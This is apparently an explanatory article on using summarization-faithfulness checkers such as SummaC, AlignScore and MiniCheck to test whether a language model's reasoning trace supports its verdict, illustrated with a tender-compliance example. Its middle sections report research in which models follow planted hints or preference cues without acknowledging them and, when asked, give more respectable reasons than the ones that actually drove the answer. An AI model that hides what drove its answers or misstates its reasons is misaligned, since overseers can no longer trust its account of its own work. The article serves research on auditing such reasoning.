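# Using Summary-Faithfulness Metrics to Check Whether a Model's Reasoning Supports Its Verdict

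## What does it mean for reasoning to support a verdict?

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which most of the literature calls chain-of-thought. For example, given the terms of a tender and a supplier's bid, a model may write a paragraph comparing the two and then a one-word verdict, such as "compliant". People who rely on the verdict often take the paragraph as the grounds for it, and so do many researchers. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that in 21.7% of them, a central claim depends on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model works.

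A person can check one such paragraph against its answer in a minute or two, but checking every output of a system in daily use takes a program. Researchers in automatic summarization have already built similar programs, because summarizers sometimes add claims that are not in the source document. Some of these programs test whether the document entails the summary, while others generate questions and compare the answers found in each text. Both kinds take any pair of texts as input, so an auditor can substitute a model's reasoning for the document and its answer for the summary.

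A *reasoning trace* is the reasoning a model writes before or alongside its answer. The *verdict* is the final answer, label, score or decision that the trace accompanies. A *checker* is any automatic method that scores whether one text supports another. A premise *entails* a hypothesis if someone reading the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. "The bid promises delivery in six weeks" entails "The bid promises delivery in more than 30 days", but not "The bid is the cheapest". A false premise can still entail a hypothesis, which matters when a language model wrote the premise.

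### Four properties that come apart

Suppose a tender requires delivery within 30 days and a price under a cap. A bid promises delivery in six weeks at a price under the cap. A model writes: "The tender requires delivery within 30 days. The bid promises delivery in six weeks. Its price is under the cap. The bid meets the requirements." The model's verdict is "compliant".

The verdict is not *correct*, because six weeks is 42 days. The trace does reach the same answer as the verdict, which is called *conclusion match*. *Support* is more demanding, since it requires that the reasons in the trace, taken together, justify the verdict. Here they do not, because the second sentence is enough to disqualify the bid. *Causal faithfulness* holds if the trace reflects what actually produced the verdict inside the model. The text does not show whether it does. The model may have given the price too much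 weight, or it may have copied "compliant" from an earlier evaluation in its prompt.

Small changes to the example make each property fail while the other three hold.

| The trace, and what produced the verdict | Verdict | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The trace misreads the bid as promising four weeks, notes the price and concludes that the bid is compliant. The misreading produced the verdict. | Compliant | Correctness |
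| The trace notes that six weeks exceeds 30 days, then ends with a slip: "so the bid is compliant". The comparison of delivery times produced the verdict. | Non-compliant | Conclusion match |
| The trace objects only that the bidder has its office abroad, which the tender allows, and concludes that the bid is non-compliant. That objection produced the verdict. | Non-compliant | Support |
| The trace notes that six weeks exceeds 30 days and concludes that the bid is non-compliant. A remark in the prompt that the buyer dislikes this supplier produced the verdict. | Non-compliant | Causal faithfulness |

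A checker that reads only the trace and the verdict can't catch the misread bid, because the error is a mismatch between the trace and a document the checker doesn't receive. The office abroad example poses the reverse problem, since the model's answer is correct and would get full marks for accuracy.

In real outputs, too, a trace's conclusion can match the verdict without its reasoning supporting it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model a word problem whose answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. They then changed the 24% in its trace to 20% and let it continue. The model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and then wrote, "The correct answer is therefore choice C, 4.67%." Its final answer was C, which matches the trace's conclusion but doesn't follow from its arithmetic.

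Correctness is a poor guide to the other properties. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems and combined two checks into one score: whether the trace and the answer take the same position, or the text explains the change, and whether planting flawed reasoning in the trace had any effect on the position. After controlling for model and task, they found a correlation of 0.09 between this score and accuracy, which they could not distinguish from zero. Their headline figure is that 49.7% of cases fail, but most of those failures occurred after they had planted the flawed reasoning, and mismatches in undisturbed outputs were comparatively rare.

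### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

In summarization, a summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) counts any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. One system in the study dated a London mayoral election to 2016. The year was right, but the article did not give it, so the detail was factual but unfaithful.

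Interpretability research uses "faithful" in a different sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Most chain-of-thought research has adopted this causal sense, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both definitions within a few lines of each other.

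The two senses require different evidence. Maynez and colleagues assessed summary faithfulness by having three trained annotators read each of 2,500 document-summary pairs, which is a sound method when the question concerns two texts. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in evaluating causal faithfulness, because people cannot see the process that the explanation is supposed to describe. Perfect agreement with human annotators therefore shows that a checker has learned to judge support, but it is not evidence about causes. If an auditor runs the checker on reasoning traces and publishes a "faithfulness score" of 0.93, many readers will think the number measures how honestly the model reports its own workings.

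Researchers who study reasoning do not use "faithfulness" consistently either. In *FACT-E* (2026), "intra-chain faithfulness" means that the steps of a trace follow from one another and are correct in content, which is closer to support. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes a definition based on consistency from a stronger one based on intervention, and notes that a consistent chain may still be an explanation composed after the fact. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the existing tests of causal faithfulness use only a model's outputs, and so measure whether the model is consistent with itself.

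Another, smaller mismatch is in how direct the support is. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate summaries, instructs the evaluator to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails each of its claims. Verdicts rarely follow from their reasons that directly. To conclude "non-compliant" from the tender and the bid, a reader has to convert weeks into days, compare two numbers and know that one failed condition is enough.

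### What the hint experiments found

Researchers can test causal faithfulness by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. In the most common design, they add a hint to the prompt, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023) gave models a subtle hint by reordering the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right one always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for whatever answer the model had picked.

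Lanham and colleagues intervened on the trace instead of the prompt. They cut traces off after each sentence, asked a 175-billion-parameter model for its answer at that point, and counted how often the answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. When the answer does not change, the reasoning is *post hoc*, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was already fixed. Lanham and colleagues note that post hoc reasoning might still be faithful. But on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without a trace, so even a flawless trace added little to its accuracy.

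*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the hint design to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint in exam-style questions. According to Barez and colleagues, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

These rates vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with hints that pointed to a wrong option, including one that attributed that option to a Stanford professor. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the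 new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judging was more generous. Judging affects the results considerably, since one classifier put the overall rate at 69.7% and another put it at 82.6% on the same outputs. Barez and colleagues also relay other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. It would be unwise to quote any single percentage as a property of a model. Even so, by either classifier, at least one in six of the changed answers came with a trace that didn't mention the hint.

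Asking the model what it relied on does not solve the problem. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) reports Walden and Wanner's (2026) finding that models deny having relied on hints even when asked directly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures a related effect. The researchers asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein, because of a hatred of humans. The expected name appeared in over 99% of lists without the inserted sentence and in between 8% and 26% with it. When asked why the name was missing, the three models gave the planted reason in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases, and otherwise mostly gave more respectable reasons, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields.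 When the planted reason was milder, one model disclosed it 70.9% of the time.

In that experiment the trace did drive the answer, but the explanation written afterwards did not reveal this. What an auditor can detect therefore depends on which text they have kept. In Young's data, a rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to users.

More recent work uses cues that models meet in ordinary use. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, told 15 open-weight models about a user's leanings, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails. All 15 models more often followed the preference without recording that decision in the trace when the cue came through a tool. A strong language model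 also scored how far each answer was tailored to a preference. It ranked a cue-following answer above another answer about 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Showing it the trace as well added at most two percentage points, and no detectable amount for cues from tools.

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes a structure that would produce this pattern, in which a belief already present in the model causes both the trace and the answer. The trace then explains the answer without having led to it. In the example of the disliked supplier's bid, the prompt settled the verdict, and the model then wrote that six weeks exceeds 30 days, which is true and enough to justify the verdict. A justification written after the verdict is settled can still fully support it, so a checker that measures only support is correct to pass it.

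### What a check of text is still good for

Hint experiments need a model that researchers can run again with a prompt they control, and often none is available. The transcripts may be a year old, or they may come from a supplier who has since replaced the model. Santano makes this the main argument for checking consistency, which needs only the stored text, and sorts the failures into six types. Passing the check doesn't establish what caused the verdict, but a failure is informative whatever its cause. If the trace says six weeks and the verdict says "compliant", the model may have been confused, or something unstated may have determined the verdict, but either way the trace is not good grounds for the verdict.

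Barez and colleagues describe three ways in which traces mislead, and reading the text exposes only one of them, the silent correction. For instance, a model computes the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the right value, 13, without comment. The second, rationalizing a hinted answer, shows up only when someone varies the prompt. Detecting the third, hidden shortcuts such as a memorized pattern behind an apparently step-by-step sum, requires access to the model's internals.

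### Grading a checker

Suppose an auditor has 200 tender verdicts, and people who read all of them agree that the traces fail to support 20. A checker flags 25 verdicts, of which 15 are among those 20. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Its *recall* is the share of the unsupported verdicts that it flags, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here and falls towards zero if either does.

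The auditor can calculate F1 for the supported verdicts in the same way. The checker passes 175 outputs, 170 of them correctly, and should have passed 180, so its F1 is 0.96. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which is 0.81 here. Unlike accuracy, it gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. A checker that passed all 200 outputs without reading them would have an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of 0.47.

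## How do entailment checkers score a summary?

Neural summarizers write new sentences instead of copying them from the article, and by 2020 those sentences were fluent but often wrong. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and more than 70% of the summaries contained details the article did not support. Even for the best system, about 90% of the unsupported details were false.

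The standard automatic score at the time, ROUGE, did not catch this. ROUGE counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but one system's summary called him Nigel Goldsmith, a UKIP leader who was already mayor. That summary had a single-word ROUGE score of 45.7, above the 38.4 average of the best system in the study. Over the whole set, the rank correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' judgements of faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20. An entailment classifier reached 0.43, which is moderate at best but more than twice as high.

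Word overlap fails most plainly when two texts use the same words in a different order. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 checking methods on 11 datasets, includes thousands of such pairs. In one pair, the first sentence names Tommy Lee as the producer of some tracks and Michael Beinhorn as the drummer, and the other swaps their roles. The study measures performance by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen supported text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Word overlap scored 51.1 on these pairs, compared with 50 for guessing.

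### Scoring one sentence at a time

An *NLI (natural language inference) model* is a classifier that takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither (neutral). The obvious way to check a summary is to use the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, but early attempts went badly. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which choosing summaries by NLI score increased the number of errors, and another in which NLI models were right 52% of the time on a two-way decision.

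They attributed the problem to length, since NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and an article is much longer. In their main example, a model assigned a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary. When they ran the same model on pairs of sentences, the probability that any one document sentence entailed the third summary sentence was at most 0.04.

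SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. The entailment probabilities form a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. Here is a small one, with invented scores:

| Source sentence | "The council has bought electric buses." | "Every route will be electric by next month." |
|---|---|---|
| The council bought twelve electric buses in March. | 0.9 | 0.1 |
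| They will replace diesel buses on two routes. | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Drivers start their training next month. | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.9** | **0.3** |

SummaC keeps the highest score in each column, on the idea that a summary sentence needs only one good source sentence behind it. It then averages over the summary sentences. If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

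score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

which here is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6.

The average can be high even when one sentence scores low. If nine sentences of a summary each have a maximum of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.3, the summary scores 0.84. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest maximum instead of the average, though this rejects more good summaries.

Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because one spuriously high score is enough to pass a summary sentence, and a 50-sentence article gives the NLI model 50 chances to produce one. SummaC's learned variant instead uses all the scores in a column, sorting them into equal-width bins. With five bins, the column 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 becomes the counts 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the column 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 becomes 1, 2, 0, 0, 0. A small trained layer multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results to get one score per summary sentence, and the method averages these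 scores as before. Laban and colleagues used 50 bins and learned the weights from 10,000 summaries, some intact and some with errors introduced by simple rules. The drawback is that readers can't trace a low score back to a particular source sentence.

The SummaC paper tested both versions on six annotated datasets and reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported texts that a checker passes and the share of unsupported texts that it catches. For the tender checker described earlier, these shares are 94% and 75%, so its balanced accuracy is 85%. Guessing gives 50%. The learned version of SummaC scored 74.4% and the simple version scored 72.1%. The best earlier method, which relied on question answering, scored 69.4%.

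Length was only part of the problem. With an NLI model trained on a standard set of sentence pairs, comparing the whole article with the whole summary scored 56.4%, while the simple sentence-by-sentence method scored 70.3%. Laban and colleagues then used a model whose training data also included VitaminC, a dataset of claims that one version of a Wikipedia passage supports and another refutes. The better training data raised both methods to 72.1%, eliminating the simple sentence-by-sentence method's advantage.

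### Longer premises and different training data

The main model in *TRUE* scores a generated text without splitting it or its source. The model is T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained further on Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose examples people wrote to fool earlier NLI models. It takes the entire source as the premise and the entire generated text as the hypothesis, and the entailment probability is the score.

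The larger T5 checker had an average AUC of 81.5, compared with 81.4 for the simple version of SummaC and 63.8 for word overlap. Size helped the T5 design, since a smaller T5 trained in the same way reached only 76.8, but SummaC got nearly the same result as the larger T5 using an NLI model with about 60 million parameters. Both checkers were less accurate on sources longer than about 200 words, and both missed small distortions. For example, one source describes "philately" as the English version of a French word that Georges Herpin coined. The generated text called "philately" itself a French word that Herpin coined, and both checkers passed it.

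Zha and colleagues introduced AlignScore in 2023, which compares a summary with chunks of the source as a compromise between single sentences and the whole document. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summary into sentences. It scores each sentence against each chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages those scores. This is SummaC's procedure with larger source units and a different scoring model. Zha and colleagues converted data from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification, into pairs of a context and a claim, and trained one alignment model on 4.7 million of them.

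Much of that data was unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found poor examples in it, such as correct answers labeled as wrong. They cleaned the data, trained the same base model on about a tenth of it, and raised the overall score from 83.2 to 84.1. They also found that small changes to a name or a number could mislead AlignScore. Other checkers share this sensitivity to wording.

Claims that depend on several sentences at once are harder to check. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from a radio discussion. One speaker reports that airlines will blame both the weather and labour problems, and an expert replies that he understands about the weather but that labour is within the airlines' control. A language model summarized this as experts disagreeing that either factor is beyond the airlines' control. To find the error, a checker has to break the claim into its parts and compare the expert's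 reply with the first speaker's statement.

Existing training sets contain few examples like this, so the researchers generated their own. They had GPT-3.5 break a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only in combination, and then wrote a document containing all the sentences. This gave them a supported example. To make an unsupported one, they left out one sentence of a pair and had GPT-4 write the document again. In a second method, they removed sentences one at a time from real articles and had GPT-4 judge which facts the remaining text still supported.

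These two methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples. The researchers added 21,000 from Adversarial NLI and trained a model with 770 million parameters, also called MiniCheck. Without the synthetic examples, the same model's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. An effect this large is somewhat surprising, since the researchers checked 80 of the synthetic examples by hand and found about a fifth of the labels wrong.

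### How the ranking changed with newer text

The first tests overstated how well the checkers worked. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the checkers' balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower for the newest systems than for the oldest. SummaC's learned variant fell from 78.9% to 70.3%. The older systems had written most of the summaries in the pool and made blatant errors, such as repeating themselves, so high average scores mostly reflected success at catching errors that newer systems no longer made. The one-sentence BBC summaries showed no such trend, and no checker was best on both the BBC summaries and the CNN and Daily Mail ones.

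*MiniCheck* moved the test to claims that come mostly from recent large language models and include answers to questions as well as summaries. Its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, originally combined ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. The 2024 results below use the same rule to set the cut-off on every dataset.

| Checker | What it compares with the claim | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
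|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, a later version of the *TRUE* model | Whole source | 11 billion | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| SummaC, learned layer | Single sentences | 60 million | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| SummaC, maximum and average | Single sentences | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | Chunks of about 350 tokens | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | Chunks of about 500 tokens | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
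| GPT-4, given an instruction | Whole source | Not published | 75.3% | $107 |

T5 and SummaC had tied in *TRUE*, but here T5 came last. SummaC's learned variant did worse than the simple one mainly because of the cut-off. With a separate cut-off for each dataset, the learned variant rose to 71.3%, while T5 rose only to 62.9%. The 2022 ranking did not hold for this newer kind of text, so it may not hold for reasoning traces, which are newer still.

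### Where the leading checkers stand

All of the designs above are now historical baselines. MiniCheck's developers followed it with a 7-billion-parameter version. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports that this version scores 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. General models have caught up without special training. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B, an open model, at 77.6%.

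By November 2026 the top five systems on the public leaderboard were "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best of these, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5% and the fifth scored 78.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for their own system, which combines three models and which their company sells. They estimate a 95% interval about two points wide, so the order of the leading systems means very little. Their system's advantage over nimble-v4-max also comes from a single dataset, the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where it scored 76.5% and nimble-v4-max scored 67.6%. On the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 80.6% and their system 79.8%.

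The best score has risen by about four points since GPT-4's 75.3% in 2024, on a benchmark that has since gained an eleventh dataset. This is slower than language models' progress elsewhere, and errors in the labels may be part of the reason. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and judged 117 to be mislabelled and another 159 to be ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous cases reduced the number of summaries labelled unsupported in its CNN and Daily Mail sample from 47 to 21. Hobbs and Hinson's lead comes from this dataset, and the full version contains only 57 unsupported summaries.

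Cleaning the labels also changed the ranking. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth, behind OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models it had previously beaten. Seo and colleagues used language models to find the suspicious labels, which may have favoured language models somewhat, although they excluded the four models they had used from the ranking.

It is also hard to tell from the averages which errors a checker makes. Godbole and Jia compared the claims that GPT-4 Turbo and the larger MiniCheck model flagged as unsupported. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one model were flagged by both. On a dataset of expert questions, the two had the same balanced accuracy but made different errors. GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of supported claims and flagged 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse.

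Current checkers mostly err towards acceptance. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models on their own, and each passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 66% of unsupported ones. If an auditor runs such a checker on 200 claims, of which 20 are unsupported, it will catch about 13 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 20 supported ones. Most of its flags will be false alarms, even though its score of nearly 78% is close to the best available.

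### What the designs take for granted

All of these checkers treat the source as true. This is reasonable for a published news article, but nobody has vouched for a paragraph that a language model has just written, and the checkers miss errors in it like the misread bid.

These checkers are also designed for claims that mostly restate the source. A typical claim in a summary condenses or rewords one or two sentences of the article. Even MiniCheck's synthetic examples, which were meant to be difficult, combine just two sentences for each fact. Seo and colleagues found that the larger MiniCheck fell well behind o1 on two benchmarks where verifying a claim takes several steps of reasoning. Extra training on synthetic multi-step examples narrowed the gap, so the weakness comes at least partly from the training data.

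Because a summary restates its document, most of these methods use only two labels. *MiniCheck* merges "contradiction" with "neutral" because documents seldom contradict the claims in its benchmark. Someone auditing verdicts would want to keep those labels separate, since a trace that argues for the opposite verdict has a different fault from one that is merely incomplete.

The assumption that matters most for reasoning is that the evidence for a claim is in one place, which is a single sentence for SummaC and a single chunk for AlignScore. Godbole and Jia tested the effect of splitting documents by running the larger MiniCheck on whole documents and on chunks of 500 tokens. They looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any one chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, splitting the document changed the verdict on more than 10% of these claims from supported to unsupported.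 Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. Reading the whole source avoids this problem, but a checker can still do worse on longer sources. One of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested scored 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more.

In the tender example, suppose the source is "The tender requires delivery within 30 days" and "The bid promises delivery in six weeks", and the claim is "The bid misses the delivery deadline". The first sentence doesn't mention the bid, and the second doesn't mention the deadline, so a good NLI model should call each one neutral toward the claim. Both entailment scores in the claim's column are then low, and so is their maximum. SummaC would mark the claim as unsupported, although the two sentences together prove it. Scoring adjacent sentences in pairs would fix this case, but not one in which the deadline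 appears at the start of a long trace and the delivery date near the end.

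## How can a reasoning trace and its verdict be posed as an entailment problem?

A one-word verdict such as "Compliant" must be combined with the question it answers to form a full statement, because an NLI model compares two statements. If the question is "Does the bid meet the tender's requirements?", the verdict becomes "The bid meets the tender's requirements." The auditor then gives the model the reasoning trace as the premise and this sentence as the hypothesis. The auditor treats a high entailment score as evidence that the trace supports the verdict, and sends outputs with low scores to a person for review.

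### Turning a question and an answer into a statement

Researchers first automated this conversion for reading questions, where the premise is a passage and the answer is a name or short phrase. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this to get more varied training data for NLI models. Their system turns "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" into "Liz called Taylor." They collected about 100,000 human-written or human-corrected statements and trained a neural model on them. Its output matched a human version exactly only about half the time. Many of the differences did little harm, since raters scored its sentences for completeness 0.2 to 0.3 points below the human ones on a five-point scale. Others changed the meaning, as when "Johnson crashed into the wall" became "Johnson shot into the wall".

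*Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) uses the conversion to check answers. One model picks an answer from a passage, and a second turns the question and answer into a statement. A third rewrites the sentence containing the answer so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place". An NLI model then judges whether the rewritten sentence entails the statement. In the paper's main example, the question is who plays the bad guy in that series. The answer, Ted Danson, is right, but the NLI model rejects it because the sentence describes his character only as having designed a heaven-like utopia.

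Chen and colleagues read 300 cases in which their NLI model's judgement disagreed with the benchmark. In 67 of them, the answer was right but the text given to the model did not support it. Rejecting these answers counts as an error on the benchmark, which records only whether answers are correct, but an auditor checking for support would want them rejected.

Conversion caused only 7 of the 300 errors, but some of these could let wrong answers pass. One question asked how old the vice president of the United States was. The question-answering model answered "Mike Pence", and the converter wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States." That was true at the time, so a passage about Pence could entail it, and the wrong answer would pass. Another question opened with a long sentence about Theodore Roosevelt founding the Progressive Party and then asked for the party's other name.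 The converter copied the opening sentence and left out the answer, so the checker would have given every answer the same score.

Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, had more trouble turning questions and answers into statements. Their converters, regardless of size, often dropped the answer when the question was long or complex. Forcing the answer into the sentence produced bad grammar, so they instead appended the answer to the end of any statement that contained fewer than half of its tokens.

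Audit questions also tend to be long, but they tend to stay the same from one output to the next. Someone auditing 5,000 tender verdicts can write one statement for "compliant" and one for "non-compliant" by hand, without a converter. The errors above are likely to matter mainly for free-form answers.

### Letters, scores and refusals

An auditor has to find the verdict before converting it. *LogicTrack* (2026), which audits reasoning with logic solvers, looks first for a boxed answer, then for answer tags or a phrase such as "the answer is" in the final sentences, and otherwise records the output as unanswered. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a program that extracted Claude's answers on a news-classification task searched for the category names in a fixed order, starting with "world", and mistook passing mentions of that word for the answer. Measured accuracy was 27%,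 but it rose to 86% when the program searched the last three lines first. An entailment checker given the original program's verdicts would have flagged many sound traces.

An NLI model can't assess the statement "The answer is C" without the options. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) turns each option into a statement, so a question with four options gives four hypotheses. Scoring all four shows whether the trace supports the chosen option more than the others. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati ranked options this way and found the contradiction score at least as informative as the entailment score. The contradiction score's correlation with the right answer was −0.47, compared with 0.37 for entailment. But a low contradiction score alone is weak evidence for an option, since a wrong option may go beyond the premise without contradicting it.

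A numerical score has a similar problem. A checker can't determine whether "The bid scores 3 out of 5 for delivery" follows from a trace without a definition of 3. If the rubric defines 3 as missing the deadline by less than two weeks, the auditor can use that definition as the hypothesis and the definitions of 2 and 4 as competing hypotheses.

The auditor needs to sort refusals by hand or by rule. "The bid gives no delivery date, so I cannot assess it" makes a claim about the evidence, which the auditor can test like any other. A refusal on policy grounds makes no claim about the bid, so there is no entailment to test. If the NLI model returns neutral for both "compliant" and "non-compliant", that alone doesn't establish that the verdict "cannot be determined" is supported, because the model also returns neutral when it fails to combine information from two sentences. The auditor should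 count all refusals separately, because adding them to the unsupported verdicts would inflate the inconsistency rate.

### What belongs in the premise

A trace often relies on rules that only the question or the rubric states. Suppose it says "The bid promises delivery in six weeks, which is too long." A reader who has the tender's rules can follow this, but an NLI model that receives only the trace has no deadline to compare with the six weeks. Adding the rules to the premise supplies that deadline. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also puts the question in the premise, before the trace, and uses "The final answer is:" followed by the answer as the hypothesis.

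Adding the evidence to the premise is riskier than adding the rules. In the earlier example, the only objection in the trace is to the bidder's office abroad, but the tender and the bid together entail "non-compliant". A checker with both documents in its premise could pass that verdict regardless of the trace, so its score would measure whether the verdict is correct rather than whether the trace supports it. The premise should usually include the rules but not the bid.

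Even the rules can reveal the answer if the question is leading. An auditor can test for this by running the checker once without the trace. If the hypothesis scores 0.80 without the trace, a score of 0.85 with it is very weak evidence that the reasoning supports the verdict.

### An early use of the method

Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022), in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, applied entailment to a model's own explanations. They wanted a question-answering system whose stated evidence limits what it can answer. Their "student", a fine-tuned language model, first adds bracketed notes to a passage so that each sentence stands alone, as in "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". It then selects a short stretch of the annotated passage as its rationale and answers from that rationale without seeing the passage again. The "teacher", the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM,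 supplied the training examples by giving a rationale and then an answer with the whole passage in view, as in ordinary chain-of-thought.

To find out how often rationales and answers agreed, the researchers gave an NLI model the rationale as the premise. The hypothesis was a fixed frame: *The answer to "[question]" is "[predicted answer]"*. This is clumsy English, but it can't lose the answer. The NLI model was a large T5 very similar to the one in *TRUE*, and its training data covered six datasets. It judged that the rationale entailed the answer at these rates:

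| Source of the rationale | QuoRef | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Student, with bracketed notes | 64% | 81% |
| Teacher, with bracketed notes | 47% | 76% |
| Teacher, without notes | 36% | 75.5% |

QuoRef's questions depend on working out whom "she" or "the artist" refers to, which is probably why the notes made so much more difference there. The student's lead is also unsurprising, since the student had only the rationale to answer from.

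All six percentages are the checker's own output, so they don't measure how often it was right. The study's human raters judged whether answers were correct given the passage, not whether the checker was right. As a safeguard, Eisenstein and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each accompanied an unrelated answer. The entailment rate fell below 1%, so the checker was not passing everything, but unrelated text is the easiest kind to reject. A harder case from their error analysis is a question about the country in which Rakoto Frah's troupe won a gold medal. The rationale describes the win and mentions competitors from "a variety of countries", but never names the country where the troupe won.

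Entailment and accuracy also moved in opposite directions for the teacher on QuoRef. Adding notes raised its entailment rate from 36% to 47% but lowered its share of exactly correct answers from 57.9% to 50.6%. Some of the rise in entailment may only be because rationales with names instead of pronouns are easier for the NLI model to score.

### When the conflict lies between sentences

These rationales were short extracts, but a reasoning trace spreads its reasons over many sentences. In the running example, the verdict is "compliant" and the trace has four sentences, ending with "The bid meets the requirements." If we set that last sentence aside for now, a checker that works like SummaC scores each of the other three against the hypothesis "The bid meets the tender's requirements" and keeps the highest entailment score. The scores below are invented.

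| Trace sentence | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The tender requires delivery within 30 days. | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| The bid promises delivery in six weeks. | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Its price is under the cap. | 0.70 | 0.01 |
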